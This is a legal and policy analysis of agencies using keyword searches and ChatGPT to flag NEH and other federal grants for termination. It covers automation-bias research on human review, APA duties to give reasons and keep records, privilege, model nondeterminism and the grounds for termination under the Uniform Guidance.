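Suppose the official with legal authority to decide receives 400 flagged grants and is under no outside pressure. Each comes with a one-paragraph summary and the software's reason for the flag. She reads them all in four hours and approves every termination.

A court would probably hold that she made the decision. She had the authority to terminate the grants, so the NEH ruling on ultra vires action does not help the grantees. She was free to reject any flag, and the software did not override her. A claim under the 1936 *Morgan* decision would probably fail too, because no statute required a hearing and she did read something about each grant. The 1941 *Morgan* decision would make it hard for the grantees to question her about how closely she read.

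Her review is much weaker than that result suggests. Four hours for 400 grants is 36 seconds each, enough to read a short paragraph but not to open an application or check the terms of an award. She has no way to notice if a summary is misleading. The FDA case does not fully resolve this problem, because the summaries there covered both the objections and the agency's replies, while hers contain only the arguments for termination.

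How much this matters depends on the reason for ending the grants. If Congress has abolished the programme, the same reason applies to all 400, and she needs to know little about any one project. If the grants are ended because each project promotes a particular idea, she has to know what each project is about, and a software label does not establish that. In that case, the grantees' better argument is that she ignored relevant evidence or gave a false reason, which is a claim under the APA and does not depend on who held the power to end the grants.

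She could fix most of this without reading every file herself. Ten programme officers could each review 40 files, at 20 minutes a file, within two working days. They could record which flags they rejected and send her the disputed cases with the arguments on both sides. The law on delegation generally allows her to rely on such work, provided she can still reject their recommendations.

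## How often do reviewers catch a program's mistakes?

People who check a program's output often miss half or more of its mistakes. In two experiments from 2026, participants corrected between 16% and 48% of an AI system's wrong answers, depending on the task and what else they saw. Michigan reversed 44% of the unemployment-fraud findings that a computer had raised and an investigator had handled. Nobody appears to have published a comparable figure for grants. The ten programme officers with 40 files each would have time to disagree with the software but might not notice when it was wrong.

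Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. It can lead a reviewer to follow a wrong flag despite evidence against it, or to miss a problem because the program didn't flag it. Following a wrong flag is the more serious error when the flag can end a grant.

### Evidence from before language models

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) is the best-known critique of human review. It surveys 41 policies from around the world. Twenty restrict decisions that a machine makes alone, fourteen stress that officials keep their discretion, and seven require "meaningful" human input. Green argues that most research gives little reason to expect any of these to work. He adds that promising oversight makes matters worse, because it reassures the public about tools that agencies should not be using and shifts blame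 to junior staff.

His examples include police in London, who judged a live facial recognition system's matches to be correct three times as often as they were. American judges override the scores that predict whether a defendant will reoffend, but often to detain people whose scores favored release. Child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, did better, overriding many of their screening tool's errors.

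Green attributes part of the problem to the task reviewers are given. An agency adopts a tool because it predicts better than its staff, then asks the same staff to spot the tool's errors. This applies less to grants, because a programme officer who has read an application knows far more about the project than a model that received one paragraph.

Experiments that Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc published in 2023 had more mixed results. Participants saw a prediction about a teacher's performance that conflicted with other evidence. They followed it about equally often whether they were told it came from an algorithm or a human expert. In a second experiment, participants were more likely to accept a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority, regardless of the prediction's source. A later study of Dutch civil servants also found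 no special deference to the algorithm, but it did not reproduce the ethnic pattern. The greater risk may therefore be that reviewers accept advice because it fits what they already expect, rather than because it comes from a machine.

### People checking a language model's labels

Deciding whether a project "relates to DEI" requires interpretation, as did the labelling in the closest experiment. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) recruited 410 online workers to label excerpts from community conversations. The main set was 200 excerpts from discussions in New York about health and vaccination, with 20 possible labels such as "mistrust or skepticism". Five people labelled each excerpt, and a label counted if at least three chose it. One group worked unaided, while other groups saw labels suggested by GPT-4 and could accept or reject them.

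The majority's labels overlapped with GPT-4's by 40% without suggestions and by 81% to 87% with them, whether or not the workers knew that the suggestions came from AI. The number of excerpts given one label, on basing vaccine decisions on data, rose from 4 to 19.

The workers who saw suggestions were also more confident, but they were no faster. They averaged 66 to 79 seconds per excerpt, compared with 54 for the unaided group, although this may be because they had to answer an extra question about the suggestions. The excerpts averaged 592 characters, or roughly 100 words, so workers spent about a minute on less text than a page of a grant application contains.

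Schroeder and colleagues found that reviewers' agreement with GPT-4 was poor evidence of its accuracy. When they used the reviewed labels as the answer key, GPT-4's score rose from 0.47 to 0.79 on a scale where 1 is perfect, although its answers had not changed. An agency that reported "our staff agreed with 85% of flags" could be measuring the same effect. The study did not establish that the unaided labels were right and GPT-4's were wrong, and the researchers warn that online workers may be easier to sway than experts. GPT-4 is also now an old model.

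### Whether a written rationale helps

ChatGPT gave NEH an explanation with every answer. Such explanations can make reviewers more or less critical, apparently depending on whether the reviewers can check them.

*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) measured how often people followed an AI's right answers and how often they replaced a wrong answer with the right one. In one experiment, 100 people tried to find the missing panel in visual puzzles. In another, 80 people answered logic questions from the US law school admission test. Each participant had ten problems, and the AI's answer was wrong on four.

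| Task | What participants saw with the AI's answer | Followed right answers | Corrected wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visual puzzles | Explanation by a language model | 84% | 16% |
| Visual puzzles | Probability of each option | 76% | 38% |
| Verbal logic | Nothing more | 63% | 28% |
| Verbal logic | Explanation by a language model | 89% | 48% |
| Verbal logic | Explanation by a human expert | 68% | 36% |
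| Verbal logic | Probability of each option | 55% | 35% |

On the logic questions, the model's explanations helped people accept right answers and correct wrong ones. On the puzzles, people who saw the model's explanations followed most of its right answers but corrected the fewest wrong ones. However, each puzzle group had only 20 people, and the differences between the groups with AI help were not statistically significant. In a smaller puzzle study with 27 people, accuracy rose from 37% to 50% when Cohen and colleagues revealed the AI's answer. Adding an explanation increased people's confidence but did not improve their accuracy further.

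The contrast is probably because a logic question includes everything needed to test the explanation. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) supports this view, citing several studies in which explanations made people more likely to agree with a model whether or not it was right. It concludes that people need relevant outside information to tell good justifications from bad ones. The official who approves 400 summaries in an afternoon does not have that information, because it is in the applications. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes the findings on explanations as conflicting.

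These percentages do not carry over directly to grants. Participants had to find the right answer among several, whereas a reviewer can correct a wrong yes-or-no flag by rejecting it, which should be easier. But correction may also be harder for grants, because the puzzles had right answers and "DEI" as Fox used it had no fixed meaning.

Rationales may be more useful for choosing which cases to check. *LLM Reasoning Predicts When Models Are Right* (2026) examined labels that language models gave to classroom talk. Correct labels tended to come with short, direct rationales that tied the label to evidence in the text, while longer, more hedged rationales were a sign of error. Fox's 120-character limit probably removed much of that difference.

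### Michigan's fraud findings

The largest official comparison of automated decisions with and without human involvement comes from Michigan, which used a computer system called MiDAS to detect unemployment-benefit fraud. From October 2013 to August 2015, MiDAS identified suspected fraud and assessed penalties, in many cases without staff involvement. The state later reviewed the results.

The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) gives the final figures for 62,784 cases in which the agency had imposed a fraud penalty and the person had not appealed. The computer had resolved 40,195 of these by itself, and the agency reversed 85% of those findings, or about 34,000. The computer had referred the other 22,589 to an investigator, and the agency reversed 44% of those, or about 10,000.

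People often quote a higher figure, 93%, for the automated cases. Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported that figure when the state had checked only some of the cases, and the completed review supersedes it. Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at 'false' unemployment claims* (2017) gives the counts behind the 93%, 20,965 out of 22,427.

These figures are not enough to conclude that investigators halved the error rate, because the computer may have sent them a different kind of case. The review also left out any suspicion that an investigator had dismissed at the time, so nobody can calculate what share of the computer's mistakes the investigators caught. However, the 44% figure does show that they missed thousands of wrong findings.

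The reasons for reversal help to explain how staff missed these mistakes. *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), an interim release from the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency, breaks down 6,872 reversals among 14,454 cases with some staff involvement. In 72% of the reversals, the agency had averaged a person's wages over a whole quarter and inferred that they had worked in weeks when they claimed benefits. An investigator who applied this rule correctly would have confirmed the mistake. The US Department of Labor later disallowed the method. In another 22.5%, the deciding information came from the claimant during the review or reached the file after the original decision, so the investigator could not have found it in the file.

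A reversal did not always mean that the person owed nothing. According to the agency, in most cases people had been overpaid but had not intended fraud. A grant flag can also lead to a wrong conclusion from a correct finding, as when a program correctly identifies a project's subject but treats that subject as a reason to end the award.

### What this means for a list of 1,500 grants

Suppose an agency has 1,500 grants, of which 150 meet its test for termination. Its tool correctly flags 90% of those, or 135, and wrongly flags 20% of the other 1,350, or 270. Two-thirds of the resulting 405 flags are wrong. The result after review depends heavily on how many wrong flags the reviewers overturn. We assume in the table that they never overturn a correct one.

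| Wrong flags overturned | Wrong terminations | All terminations | Share that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 270 | 405 | 67% |
| 20% | 216 | 351 | 62% |
| 80% | 54 | 189 | 29% |

If reviewers did as well as participants in the two larger experiments by Cohen and colleagues, between 142 and 226 wrong terminations would remain. Even if reviewers overturned 80% of the wrong flags, more than a quarter of the remaining terminations would be wrong. They would have to overturn about 94% of the wrong flags to reduce that share to a tenth.

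Reviewing the whole list takes about 34 hours at five minutes a file, less than a working week for one person, and 405 hours at an hour a file, or roughly a week for ten people. No study shows that the longer review would raise the share overturned from 20% to 80%. If it did, the extra 371 hours would prevent 162 wrong terminations. That is about 2.3 hours of staff time for each, which would cost far less than an award like Goldstein's $60,000.

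Improving the tool may be even cheaper. If it wrongly flagged 5% of the other grants instead of 20%, the list would contain about 68 wrong flags before anyone reviewed it. Green argues more generally that if an agency expects its staff to override a tool constantly, it should fix the tool or stop using it.

### Nobody seems to have re-run the NEH prompt

These calculations require an error rate for the tool, and none exists for Fox's prompt. Nobody appears to have published a re-run of the prompt or measured its consistency, although the material is available in the court exhibits that ACLS has put online, which include a spreadsheet of ChatGPT's answers.

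ProPublica came closest, using a different set of grants. Aides to Senator Ted Cruz had searched the descriptions of science grants for 699 terms, including "women" and "segregation", and compiled a database of about 3,500 awards. ProPublica gave the descriptions to one of the models behind ChatGPT and asked it to act as an investigative journalist looking for Marxist propaganda, "woke ideology" or DEI. Because that prompt assigned a role and named several targets, the results can't be used to judge how Fox's shorter question performed.

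A proper test would run each NEH description through the model several times and count how often the answer changed. People who know the field would also need to judge a random sample without seeing the model's answers, because a model can be consistently wrong. For example, it might label the history of the plastics industry as DEI every time.

### Which review designs help

Reviewers need the full file, but having access to it is not enough. According to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, links to the underlying evidence can reduce overreliance, yet few people open them. An agency could instead require the reviewer to cite the passage in the application that supports the flag. A reviewer who had to do that for the plastics project would probably have found no such passage.

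One of the few measures Green considers promising is a blind first judgment, in which reviewers record their own answer before they see the program's. However, *Justified or Just Convincing?* cites research in which similar steps reduced overreliance without making people better at telling when to rely on the machine, so they presumably also rejected more right answers. That may be acceptable for terminations, since wrongly rejecting a flag leaves an award running, while wrongly accepting one ends it. NEH already had something close to a blind judgment on every grant that Fox gave to ChatGPT, because its staff had rated each one as unconnected to DEI. Every "yes" from ChatGPT therefore disagreed with someone who knew the grant programme, and the agency could have used those disagreements to choose which cases to check.

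Requiring written reasons can make reviewers more or less likely to agree with a program. Green notes that some agencies require a written justification and a supervisor's approval before staff may override a tool, and he wants researchers to evaluate the practice. Such a rule makes it easier to agree with the program than to disagree. For grants, an agency could reverse this rule and require reasons whenever a reviewer accepts a flag.

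Seeded errors are flags that the agency knows to be wrong, mixes into the list, and removes before any letter goes out. They would measure how well reviewers catch mistakes, though none of the studies above tested whether they also make reviewers more alert. If reviewers overturned 10 of 40 seeded flags, the agency could estimate that they were catching between 14% and 40% of mistakes like those, and it would know that the review was failing before it ended any awards.

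The evidence that training helps is weaker. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) found that participants from the US Military Academy were less prone to automation bias than the general public, and suggests that training in decision-making and in AI can reduce the risk. But Green cites older research in which the bias persisted despite training and despite explicit instructions to verify the machine's output.

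### Officials also make mistakes without software

A defender of these tools can reply that reviewers need only do better than officials working alone. This argument has considerable merit. Green himself cites evidence that algorithms can predict more accurately and consistently than public servants. In the larger puzzle experiment, people without the AI got 25% of the answers right, and those with it got 54% to 61%. Experts also disagree with one another. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) reports that agreement between experts fell from 93% to 60% on the texts that divided language models most. In the year to September 2016, Michigan's administrative law judges reversed or modified the unemployment agency's decision in 41% of cases outside the fraud review, although people tend to appeal decisions that look wrong.

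The reply works less well for a mass termination. A programme officer with poor judgment affects the files she handles, and a colleague may judge the next batch differently. Fox asked ChatGPT the same loosely worded question about 1,162 grants, so any fault in the question affected all of them. An agency that relies on the comparison also has to know how often its officials are wrong without the tool, and it can find out only by having them judge a sample unaided. Green would require agencies to produce such evidence and win public approval before they adopt the tool.

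## What reasons and records must an agency produce?

An agency that ends a grant must give a reason that connects facts about the award to the decision, and it must let a court see the material behind that reason. The APA imposes both duties whether an official, a keyword search or a language model picked the award. No court appears to have held that using AI to select grants is arbitrary in itself. Judges have objected to form letters with no reason specific to the project, to agencies that ignored the harm of stopping work halfway, and to records that left out how officials chose the grants.

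Most of these rulings are preliminary, meaning the judge decided only who was likely to win. Some have also lost force because of the dispute over whether a district court may hear APA claims about grants.

### Testing a one-line rationale

Arbitrary-and-capricious review is deferential, and a short explanation can pass it. In *Camp v. Pitts* (1973), the Comptroller of the Currency, who licenses national banks, had rejected a proposed bank in a brief letter because he was not satisfied that the area needed one. The Supreme Court found the explanation curt but adequate because it gave the reason for the decision, which a court could then check against the agency's record.

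A rationale is not unlawful just because ChatGPT wrote it in one line. ChatGPT classified a project to digitise mid-twentieth-century African-American newspapers from Los Angeles and the Bay Area as DEI. Its rationale, as McMahon records, was that the project "contributes to inclusivity by preserving and sharing underrepresented voices". Five Supreme Court decisions provide the main tests for such a reason.

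In *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), the federal road-safety agency had scrapped a rule requiring airbags or automatic seatbelts in new cars without considering whether to require airbags alone. The Court held that an agency acts arbitrarily if it relies on factors Congress did not intend it to consider, ignores an important aspect of the problem, or gives an explanation that contradicts the evidence. The newspaper rationale is vulnerable on the first ground, because the NEH statute lists the culture of minority communities among the subjects to support and directs the Chairperson to give "particular regard" to traditionally underrepresented scholars and institutions. The "#DEI" tag on the plastics history is vulnerable on the third ground, because nothing in the project's description supports it.

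Under *SEC v. Chenery* (1943, and again in 1947), a court judges an agency's decision only on the reasons the agency gave when it made the decision. Government lawyers may not supply better ones later. A software-generated rationale is therefore part of the agency's reasoning, however weak, if the official relied on it when deciding, but a court should disregard one that staff generate after the termination letters go out.

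At NEH, it is unclear which document contained the official reason. ChatGPT's rationales were in DOGE's spreadsheets, but the termination letters did not mention DEI, so grantees could not have learned from them that anyone had classified their projects as DEI. One version of the letter cited the agency's "needs and priorities", an unspecified failure to comply with the award's terms, and an executive order on shrinking the bureaucracy. NEH later told a court in California that citing the order had been a mistake. Under *Chenery*, a court may not guess which reason the agency acted on.

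*FCC v. Fox Television Stations* (2009) concerned a broadcasting regulator that began to penalise isolated swear words after years of tolerating them. The Court held that an agency may change its policy without proving that the new one is better, but it must show that it knows it is changing course and give good reasons. It must explain more fully if its new findings contradict its old ones, or if people have relied on the old policy. A new administration may therefore prefer different subjects. The requirement to explain is a problem for NEH because each "yes" from ChatGPT contradicted a recent staff rating, and none of the one-line rationales explained why the staff were wrong.

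In *DHS v. Regents of the University of California* (2020), the Supreme Court set aside the Department of Homeland Security's decision to end a programme that shielded from deportation people who had come to the United States as children. It did so partly because the department had not considered how people had relied on the programme in building their studies, careers and families. A project description contains little about such reliance, so a program that reads only the description cannot consider it. ChatGPT had no way of knowing that Kadetsky had to take a year's leave, or that Jenkins, as she alleges, had given up other fellowships. Someone has to consider these losses, but the agency may still decide that its priorities outweigh them, and it can reduce them by letting work wind down.

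In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the Secretary of Commerce said he was adding a citizenship question to the census to help enforce voting-rights law. The evidence showed that he had wanted the question from the start and that his staff had looked for another department to request it. The Court rejected the explanation as contrived. Justin Fox's search for DEI rationales somewhat resembles this, because DOGE also ended most of the grants that were not flagged.

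The census case is an imperfect comparison. The Court accepted that officials may have policy preferences and unstated motives, and it objected only because the stated reason did not fit the evidence. The government admitted that it ended NEH grants for their perceived connection to DEI, and that may have been its real reason even where the supporting rationale was nonsense. If so, *State Farm* is the better argument. McMahon relied on the census case to explain why the government had to produce a fuller record, but she did not rule that ChatGPT's rationales were contrived.

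### Does each grant need its own consideration?

The APA does not expressly require an agency to consider each grant separately. Grantees argue that this duty follows from the requirement of a rational explanation, and they have had considerable success in the trial courts.

The most detailed ruling is the Northern District of California's *Thakur v. Trump* (2025), which involved six University of California researchers who had lost grants from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), the National Science Foundation (NSF) and NEH. NSF's notices asserted that staff had "carefully and individually reviewed" each award. Judge Rita Lin was not persuaded, because NSF had admitted using keyword searches, EPA's review had begun with titles and project descriptions, and the terminations came in large waves. Of the nearly 1,700 terminated NSF grants, 238 had "equity" or "equitable" in their titles.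 Some projects appeared to have lost their funding over words such as "biodiversity". Lin's response suggests that a standard sentence about human review carries little weight if other evidence contradicts it.

Lin held that ending grants by form letter was likely arbitrary. EPA had told every recipient that its project conflicted with the agency's policy on merit and fairness, or was not free from fraud, abuse, waste or duplication, or otherwise failed to serve the country's interests, so nobody could tell which reason applied. The agencies also produced no evidence that they had considered the researchers' reliance, the waste of abandoning half-finished work, or the loss to the public of unpublished results. The government argued that nobody can reasonably rely on a grant the agency has discretion to end. Following *Regents*, Lin answered that such discretion may weaken a grantee's reliance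 but does not excuse the agency from considering it.

The Ninth Circuit's *Thakur v. Trump* (2026) reversed that part of her injunction in May because the district court probably lacked jurisdiction over the claim. The appeals court said it did not need to decide whether the terminations were arbitrary, so it neither approved nor rejected Lin's reasoning. It upheld her order for researchers who had lost grants over DEI, on First Amendment grounds. The Supreme Court denied the government's petition in *Trump v. Thakur* (2026) on 16 November. That denial sets no precedent, so other courts can adopt or ignore Lin's APA analysis.

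A single grant can raise the same problem. In the District of Alaska's *Launch Alaska v. Department of the Navy* (2025), the Navy had ended a five-year energy-technology grant of nearly $5 million with $1 million still to pay. Its notice gave a one-sentence explanation that the award no longer served programme goals or agency priorities "as set forth" in a memo from the Secretary of Defense. That memo covered many grants and gave many reasons, including DEI, climate change, social science and the response to Covid-19. At the hearing, the Navy's lawyer offered fraud, waste, abuse or the need to cut back as reasons. The judge found the termination likely arbitrary because the Navy had made no factual findings about Launch Alaska itself. He added that the regulations do not require much explanation, and that a genuine mismatch with priorities would deserve great deference. A sentence or two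 about the project might therefore have been enough.

Grantees have found it harder to challenge a general practice than particular terminations. In *Urban Sustainability Directors Network v. USDA*, the federal trial court in Washington granted preliminary relief in August 2025 for five grants that the Department of Agriculture had ended, but not against the wider practice the grantees alleged. The APA directs courts to review particular agency actions, and it is easier to show that a termination letter is such an action than that a pattern of terminations is. The government also raised this objection in *Thakur*. Lin replied that plaintiffs may challenge many separate decisions at once, and that in any case the agencies' matching letters suggested a common policy.

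The government also has good precedent for deciding by category. In *Heckler v. Campbell* (1983), the Supreme Court allowed the Social Security system to decide whether jobs exist for people with a given age, education, work experience and physical capacity by using a published table, without taking evidence on the job market in every case. In *American Hospital Association v. NLRB* (1991), the Court allowed the National Labor Relations Board to settle a recurring question by rule even though its statute called for a decision "in each case". An agency with 1,500 grants can argue that it would be pointless to explain its change in priorities separately for each one.

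That argument works for the priority itself but not for the facts about a project. In the disability case, an official still had to establish each claimant's age, education and capacity before using the table. Similarly, NEH could adopt one policy against funding a lawful category of work, but it would still have to determine whether each project belonged to that category, which a software flag alone does not establish.

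In *Pacito v. Trump*, the Ninth Circuit (2026) reached different conclusions about two cuts to refugee programmes. It held that the State Department had probably not acted arbitrarily in defunding its overseas refugee operations. An executive order had limited entry to case-by-case exceptions, so the department did not need a system that could process tens of thousands of applications. That reason applied to the whole operation. But the department had probably acted arbitrarily in ending its agreements with the centres that support resettlement. According to the court's summary, it had given no reasoned explanation or factual findings for those terminations and had not considered how individual refugees relied on the centres.

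McMahon (2026), in *The Authors Guild v. National Endowment for the Humanities*, describes an email in which NEH's leaders told DOGE that staff had reviewed grants in categories and had not analyzed certain grants individually. This unusually direct evidence would have been important to the APA claim, but McMahon's final ruling did not reach that claim.

### Funding choices that courts will not review

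Before a court applies any of these tests, the government can argue that the court cannot review the choice, because the APA excludes decisions that the law commits to an agency's discretion. In *Lincoln v. Vigil* (1993), the Indian Health Service had closed a programme for disabled Native American children in the Southwest and moved the money to a nationwide effort. Congress had given the service a lump sum without requiring it to fund that programme. The Supreme Court held that courts could not review how the service divided the money, although the families could still bring constitutional claims.

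The government cites *Lincoln* in most grant cases, because a discretionary grant also involves a choice about where to spend. The argument is strongest when an agency decides which programmes to run or which new applications to fund. It is weaker when an agency ends an existing award and a statute or regulation limits the grounds for doing so, because a court then has a standard to apply.

In *Policy and Research v. HHS* (2018), the Department of Health and Human Services had awarded five-year grants for preventing teenage pregnancy, then told recipients that their projects would end early, without saying why. Judge Ketanji Brown Jackson, who now sits on the Supreme Court, accepted that *Lincoln* puts some spending choices beyond review, but held that it did not protect this decision because the department's own regulations restricted when it could terminate an award. She ruled that stopping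 the grants without explanation was arbitrary.

The Alaska judge took a similar approach. The Navy argued that he could not review how it allocated its money. He replied that he was deciding only whether the Navy had given a proper reason and followed the federal termination rules, not whether the project served the Navy's priorities. Lin also rejected the government's reviewability argument. But all of these rulings depend on having rules to enforce. If a regulation let an agency end any award whenever it judged that doing so was in its own interest, the government would have a much better case under *Lincoln*.

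### What belongs in the administrative record

A court usually reviews an agency's decision on the administrative record, which is everything the decision-makers considered, directly or indirectly. The agency compiles this record, and courts presume it is complete unless the grantee shows otherwise.

In the NEH case, the government first produced 27 documents, all from NEH's own files. They did not include the selection criteria, anything about who had applied them, or any trace of keyword searches or AI. On 18 December 2025, McMahon held that the record was incomplete. Without the missing material, she could not tell whether the agency had considered the relevant facts.

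Four days later, McMahon (2025), in *The Authors Guild v. National Endowment for the Humanities*, ordered the government to search the files of every executive agency that had played a role, including DOGE and the General Services Administration. The search also had to cover the emails and text messages, on any app, of everyone who had made or advised on the decision. The order set deadlines of 16 January 2026 for the documents and 30 January for depositions of McDonald, Wolfson, Cavanaugh and Fox.

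The government then produced about 3,700 documents, so the first 27 were less than 1% of the total. The new material included the keyword searches and the ChatGPT spreadsheets. McMahon concluded that the government had misrepresented the first record as complete.

A judge in Boston had ruled on a request for AI material six months earlier. The grantees in the NIH case asked for several kinds of material missing from the record, and Young (2025), in *Order on Motion to Complete the Administrative Record*, granted the request headed "AI Use". He denied their request for metadata, the automatically stored details of when a file was made and by whom, but left them free to seek it for their other claims. His order is only a few lines long and does not specify what an agency must disclose about AI, but it shows that a grantee can ask for such material by name and get it. Young ruled for the grantees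 under the APA three weeks later, and his *Findings of Fact, Rulings of Law, and Order* (2025) criticises NIH for "forbidding by fiat certain topics".

### What to keep when a model helps to choose

No court has listed what a record of a language model's use must contain. The table below is an inference from the rule that the record includes everything the agency considered, directly or indirectly, and from the questions a court would need to answer.

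| Item | What the agency should keep | What a court could check |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | The exact wording, including any standing instructions to the model | Whether the question matched the legal ground for termination |
| Definitions | The meaning of terms such as "DEI", and who approved it | Whether the agency applied one authorised test to every grant |
| Model version | The product, dated version, settings and date of each run | Whether anyone can repeat the test, and whether that version had known faults |
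| Inputs | The text submitted for each grant, and a note of what staff left out | Whether the model had the relevant facts |
| Outputs | Every answer, including "no" answers and repeat runs | Whether staff kept only the answers they wanted |
| Overrides | Who reviewed each flag, what they read, and why they accepted or rejected it | Whether a person considered the evidence |

The spreadsheets from the NEH case contain some of the items on this list. They preserved Fox's prompt, the project descriptions and ChatGPT's replies, so McMahon could compare each rationale with the project. Better record-keeping would not have added a definition of DEI or any overrides, because apparently neither existed.

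The legal case for keeping a model's answers, prompt and inputs is stronger than the case for keeping its version and settings. If staff paste the answers into a termination list, the answers are plainly among the materials they considered. The prompt and inputs are hard to separate from the answers, because a "yes" can't be understood without the question. An agency could object that the version and settings are not part of the record because its officials never thought about them.

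In *Small Refiner Lead Phase-Down Task Force v. EPA* (1983), a case about limits on lead in petrol, the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. held that an agency may rely on a computer model but must explain its assumptions and methods, and must defend the model if someone challenges it. The case involved a general regulation with a public comment period, rather than a decision about one grant. But the reasoning applies fairly well to grant decisions too, because a court cannot judge whether an agency relied on a tool rationally if the agency cannot say which tool it used.

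Keeping these records takes little effort. Fox's 1,162 descriptions, prompts and answers fitted in one spreadsheet, and a few more columns would have held the version, the date, the reviewer's name and the reason for accepting each flag. Recording these details as the work happens also guards against the *Chenery* problem, because a court may disregard explanations reconstructed during a lawsuit.

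### Privilege

Agencies can withhold some documents that bear on the decision. In the NEH case, 96 of the documents the government listed as privileged were still in dispute by February 2026. McMahon ordered the government to produce all 96.

The government invoked attorney-client privilege, which protects confidential requests for legal advice and the replies. But 36 of the documents involved neither of the lawyers it had named. They were mostly about how to group grants, compile lists and pass recommendations between agencies. In others, DOGE's lawyers had commented on press releases or drafted termination language. McMahon found that these lawyers did not represent NEH, because no statute authorised them to act as its counsel. A model's output would not become privileged merely because staff copied it to a lawyer.

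The deliberative-process privilege protects the advice and opinions officials give before a decision, so that officials can speak frankly. McMahon held that it did not apply where the plaintiffs' claims put the government's reasons and intent in question. Some of the documents also dealt only with carrying out decisions already made. Grantees with only an APA claim may have a harder time getting such documents. In *Oceana v. Ross* (2019), the federal appeals court in Washington held that deliberative documents are not normally part of the administrative record, so an agency there need not even list them.

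There are two good answers if an agency argues that a model's flags are privileged as preliminary recommendations. First, the privilege exists to encourage candour, and a program's output does not change because a court may read it. Second, an agency loses the privilege for a document if it adopts the reasoning as its own, as DOGE arguably did by pasting ChatGPT's rationales into its lists. Young's order in the NIH case likewise supports disclosure, since he required NIH to produce its termination forms and remarked that "guidance" is not "deliberation".

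Fox, Cavanaugh and McDonald had used Signal, a messaging app that can delete messages automatically, and the American Council of Learned Societies asked for sanctions over the lost messages. McMahon criticised the government's practices but denied the request. The council had won without the messages, so losing them had not harmed its case, and it had not proved that the officials meant to deprive it of evidence. A grantee whose only proof was a deleted chatbot history could more easily show harm, but the most severe sanctions would still require proof of intent.

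### Trade secrets

A company that supplies a classifier may object to revealing how it works. The federal Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for officials to disclose a company's secrets without legal authority, but a court can order disclosure and restrict who may see the material.

When an agency uses a general chatbot, disclosing its records conflicts less with the vendor's trade secrets than it might seem. The prompt the agency wrote, the descriptions it supplied and the answers it received don't reveal how the vendor built the model. The vendor's secrets include the model's weights, which are numerical values set during training. The agency never had the weights, so they would not normally be in its record, and reading them would not show a judge why one grant got a "yes".

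A specialised product creates more difficulty if the vendor keeps its scoring rule secret, because the agency can then report a grant's score but not the reason for it. *Chenery* requires an agency to defend its decision on the grounds it gave, and an unexplained score is hardly a ground. An official could avoid this problem by using the score only to choose which files to read, then basing the decision on what the files contain. An agency that wants to rely on the score itself should, before buying the product, secure the right to disclose the rule.

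### Answers that change between runs

Language models often generate replies partly at random, so the same prompt and description can produce "yes" on one run and "no" on the next. This matters legally because courts expect agencies to treat like cases alike or explain the difference, as the federal appeals court in Washington held in *Westar Energy v. FERC* (2007).

Suppose a model returns "yes" for a borderline description on 60% of runs. If two grants have equivalent descriptions and the agency runs each once, the chance that they get different answers is 48%. Running each description five times and taking the majority answer reduces this only to 43%. If the model returns "yes" on 95% of runs, the same method reduces the chance from 9.5% to about 0.2%. Repeated runs therefore remove most accidental differences in clear cases but only slightly reduce them in borderline ones. A split result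 is more useful as a warning that a person should read the file.

Because the same prompt can produce different outputs, an agency that kept none cannot reliably recreate the missing record by running the prompt again during a lawsuit. The vendor may also have changed or withdrawn the model. Even a matching output would show only what the model produces now. The grantee is entitled to a decision based on what the agency had in front of it when it ended the award.

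## What grounds and notice do federal grant rules require?

A federal agency can end a grant early only on a ground included in the award's terms, and it must notify the grantee in writing. The Uniform Guidance expressly provides a chance to object only when the agency accuses the grantee of breaking the rules, so a scholar who has done nothing wrong can lose an award with less process than one who misspent it.

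In 2025 agencies relied mostly on the clause about awards that no longer serve "program goals or agency priorities". In *State of New Jersey v. United States Office of Management and Budget*, Judge Talwani (2026) ruled that this clause does not cover goals and priorities that an agency adopts after making the award. If she is right, much of the software used in 2025 tested grants against the wrong standard.

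### Breach brings more protection than a change of priorities

Section 200.341 of the Uniform Guidance requires the agency to give written notice of termination, which "should" state the reasons, the effective date and the part of the award that is ending. Because the section uses "must" for other duties, an agency can argue that it does not require reasons, although the APA would still require an explanation. The section sets no minimum notice period, so a termination can take effect on the day the letter arrives.

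Section 200.342 requires every agency to have written procedures for objections, hearings and appeals, but an agency only has to let the recipient object and submit information when it imposes a remedy for noncompliance. After any other termination, the recipient gets whatever hearing or appeal another statute or regulation provides. For example, the Environmental Protection Agency's rules let recipients dispute its decisions within 30 days.

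| Protection | Termination for breach | Termination for agency priorities |
|---|---|---|
| Award terms must include the ground (200.340) | Yes | Yes |
| Written notice (200.341) | Yes | Yes |
| Agency must first consider whether special conditions would fix the problem (200.339) | Yes | No |
| Chance to object and submit information (200.342) | Yes | Only if another rule provides it |
| Payment of commitments properly made before the termination (200.343) | Yes | Yes |

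Terminations for material breach carry extra protection because the agency must report them on SAM.gov, a government database that other agencies check before making awards. According to the eCFR, the agency may not file the report until the grantee has exhausted its objections or has let 30 days pass without saying that it will appeal. If the report is wrong, the agency has three business days to correct it. A termination for agency priorities does not harm the grantee's reputation in this way, but the grantee loses the same money.

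Grantees can argue, though not strongly, that they may object to any termination. The Code of Federal Regulations' *2 CFR 200 Subpart D* (2020) lists all the termination sections, including the one with the priorities clause, under the heading "Remedies for Noncompliance". If every termination is such a remedy, every grantee may object. But a heading is weak evidence against the text below it, and ending a grant whose recipient complied with its terms is not a remedy for noncompliance in the ordinary sense.

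The Uniform Guidance is written mainly for organisations such as states, universities and charities, so an individual fellow like William Goldstein may have to rely on the termination terms in his NEH award.

### Agencies must follow their own regulations

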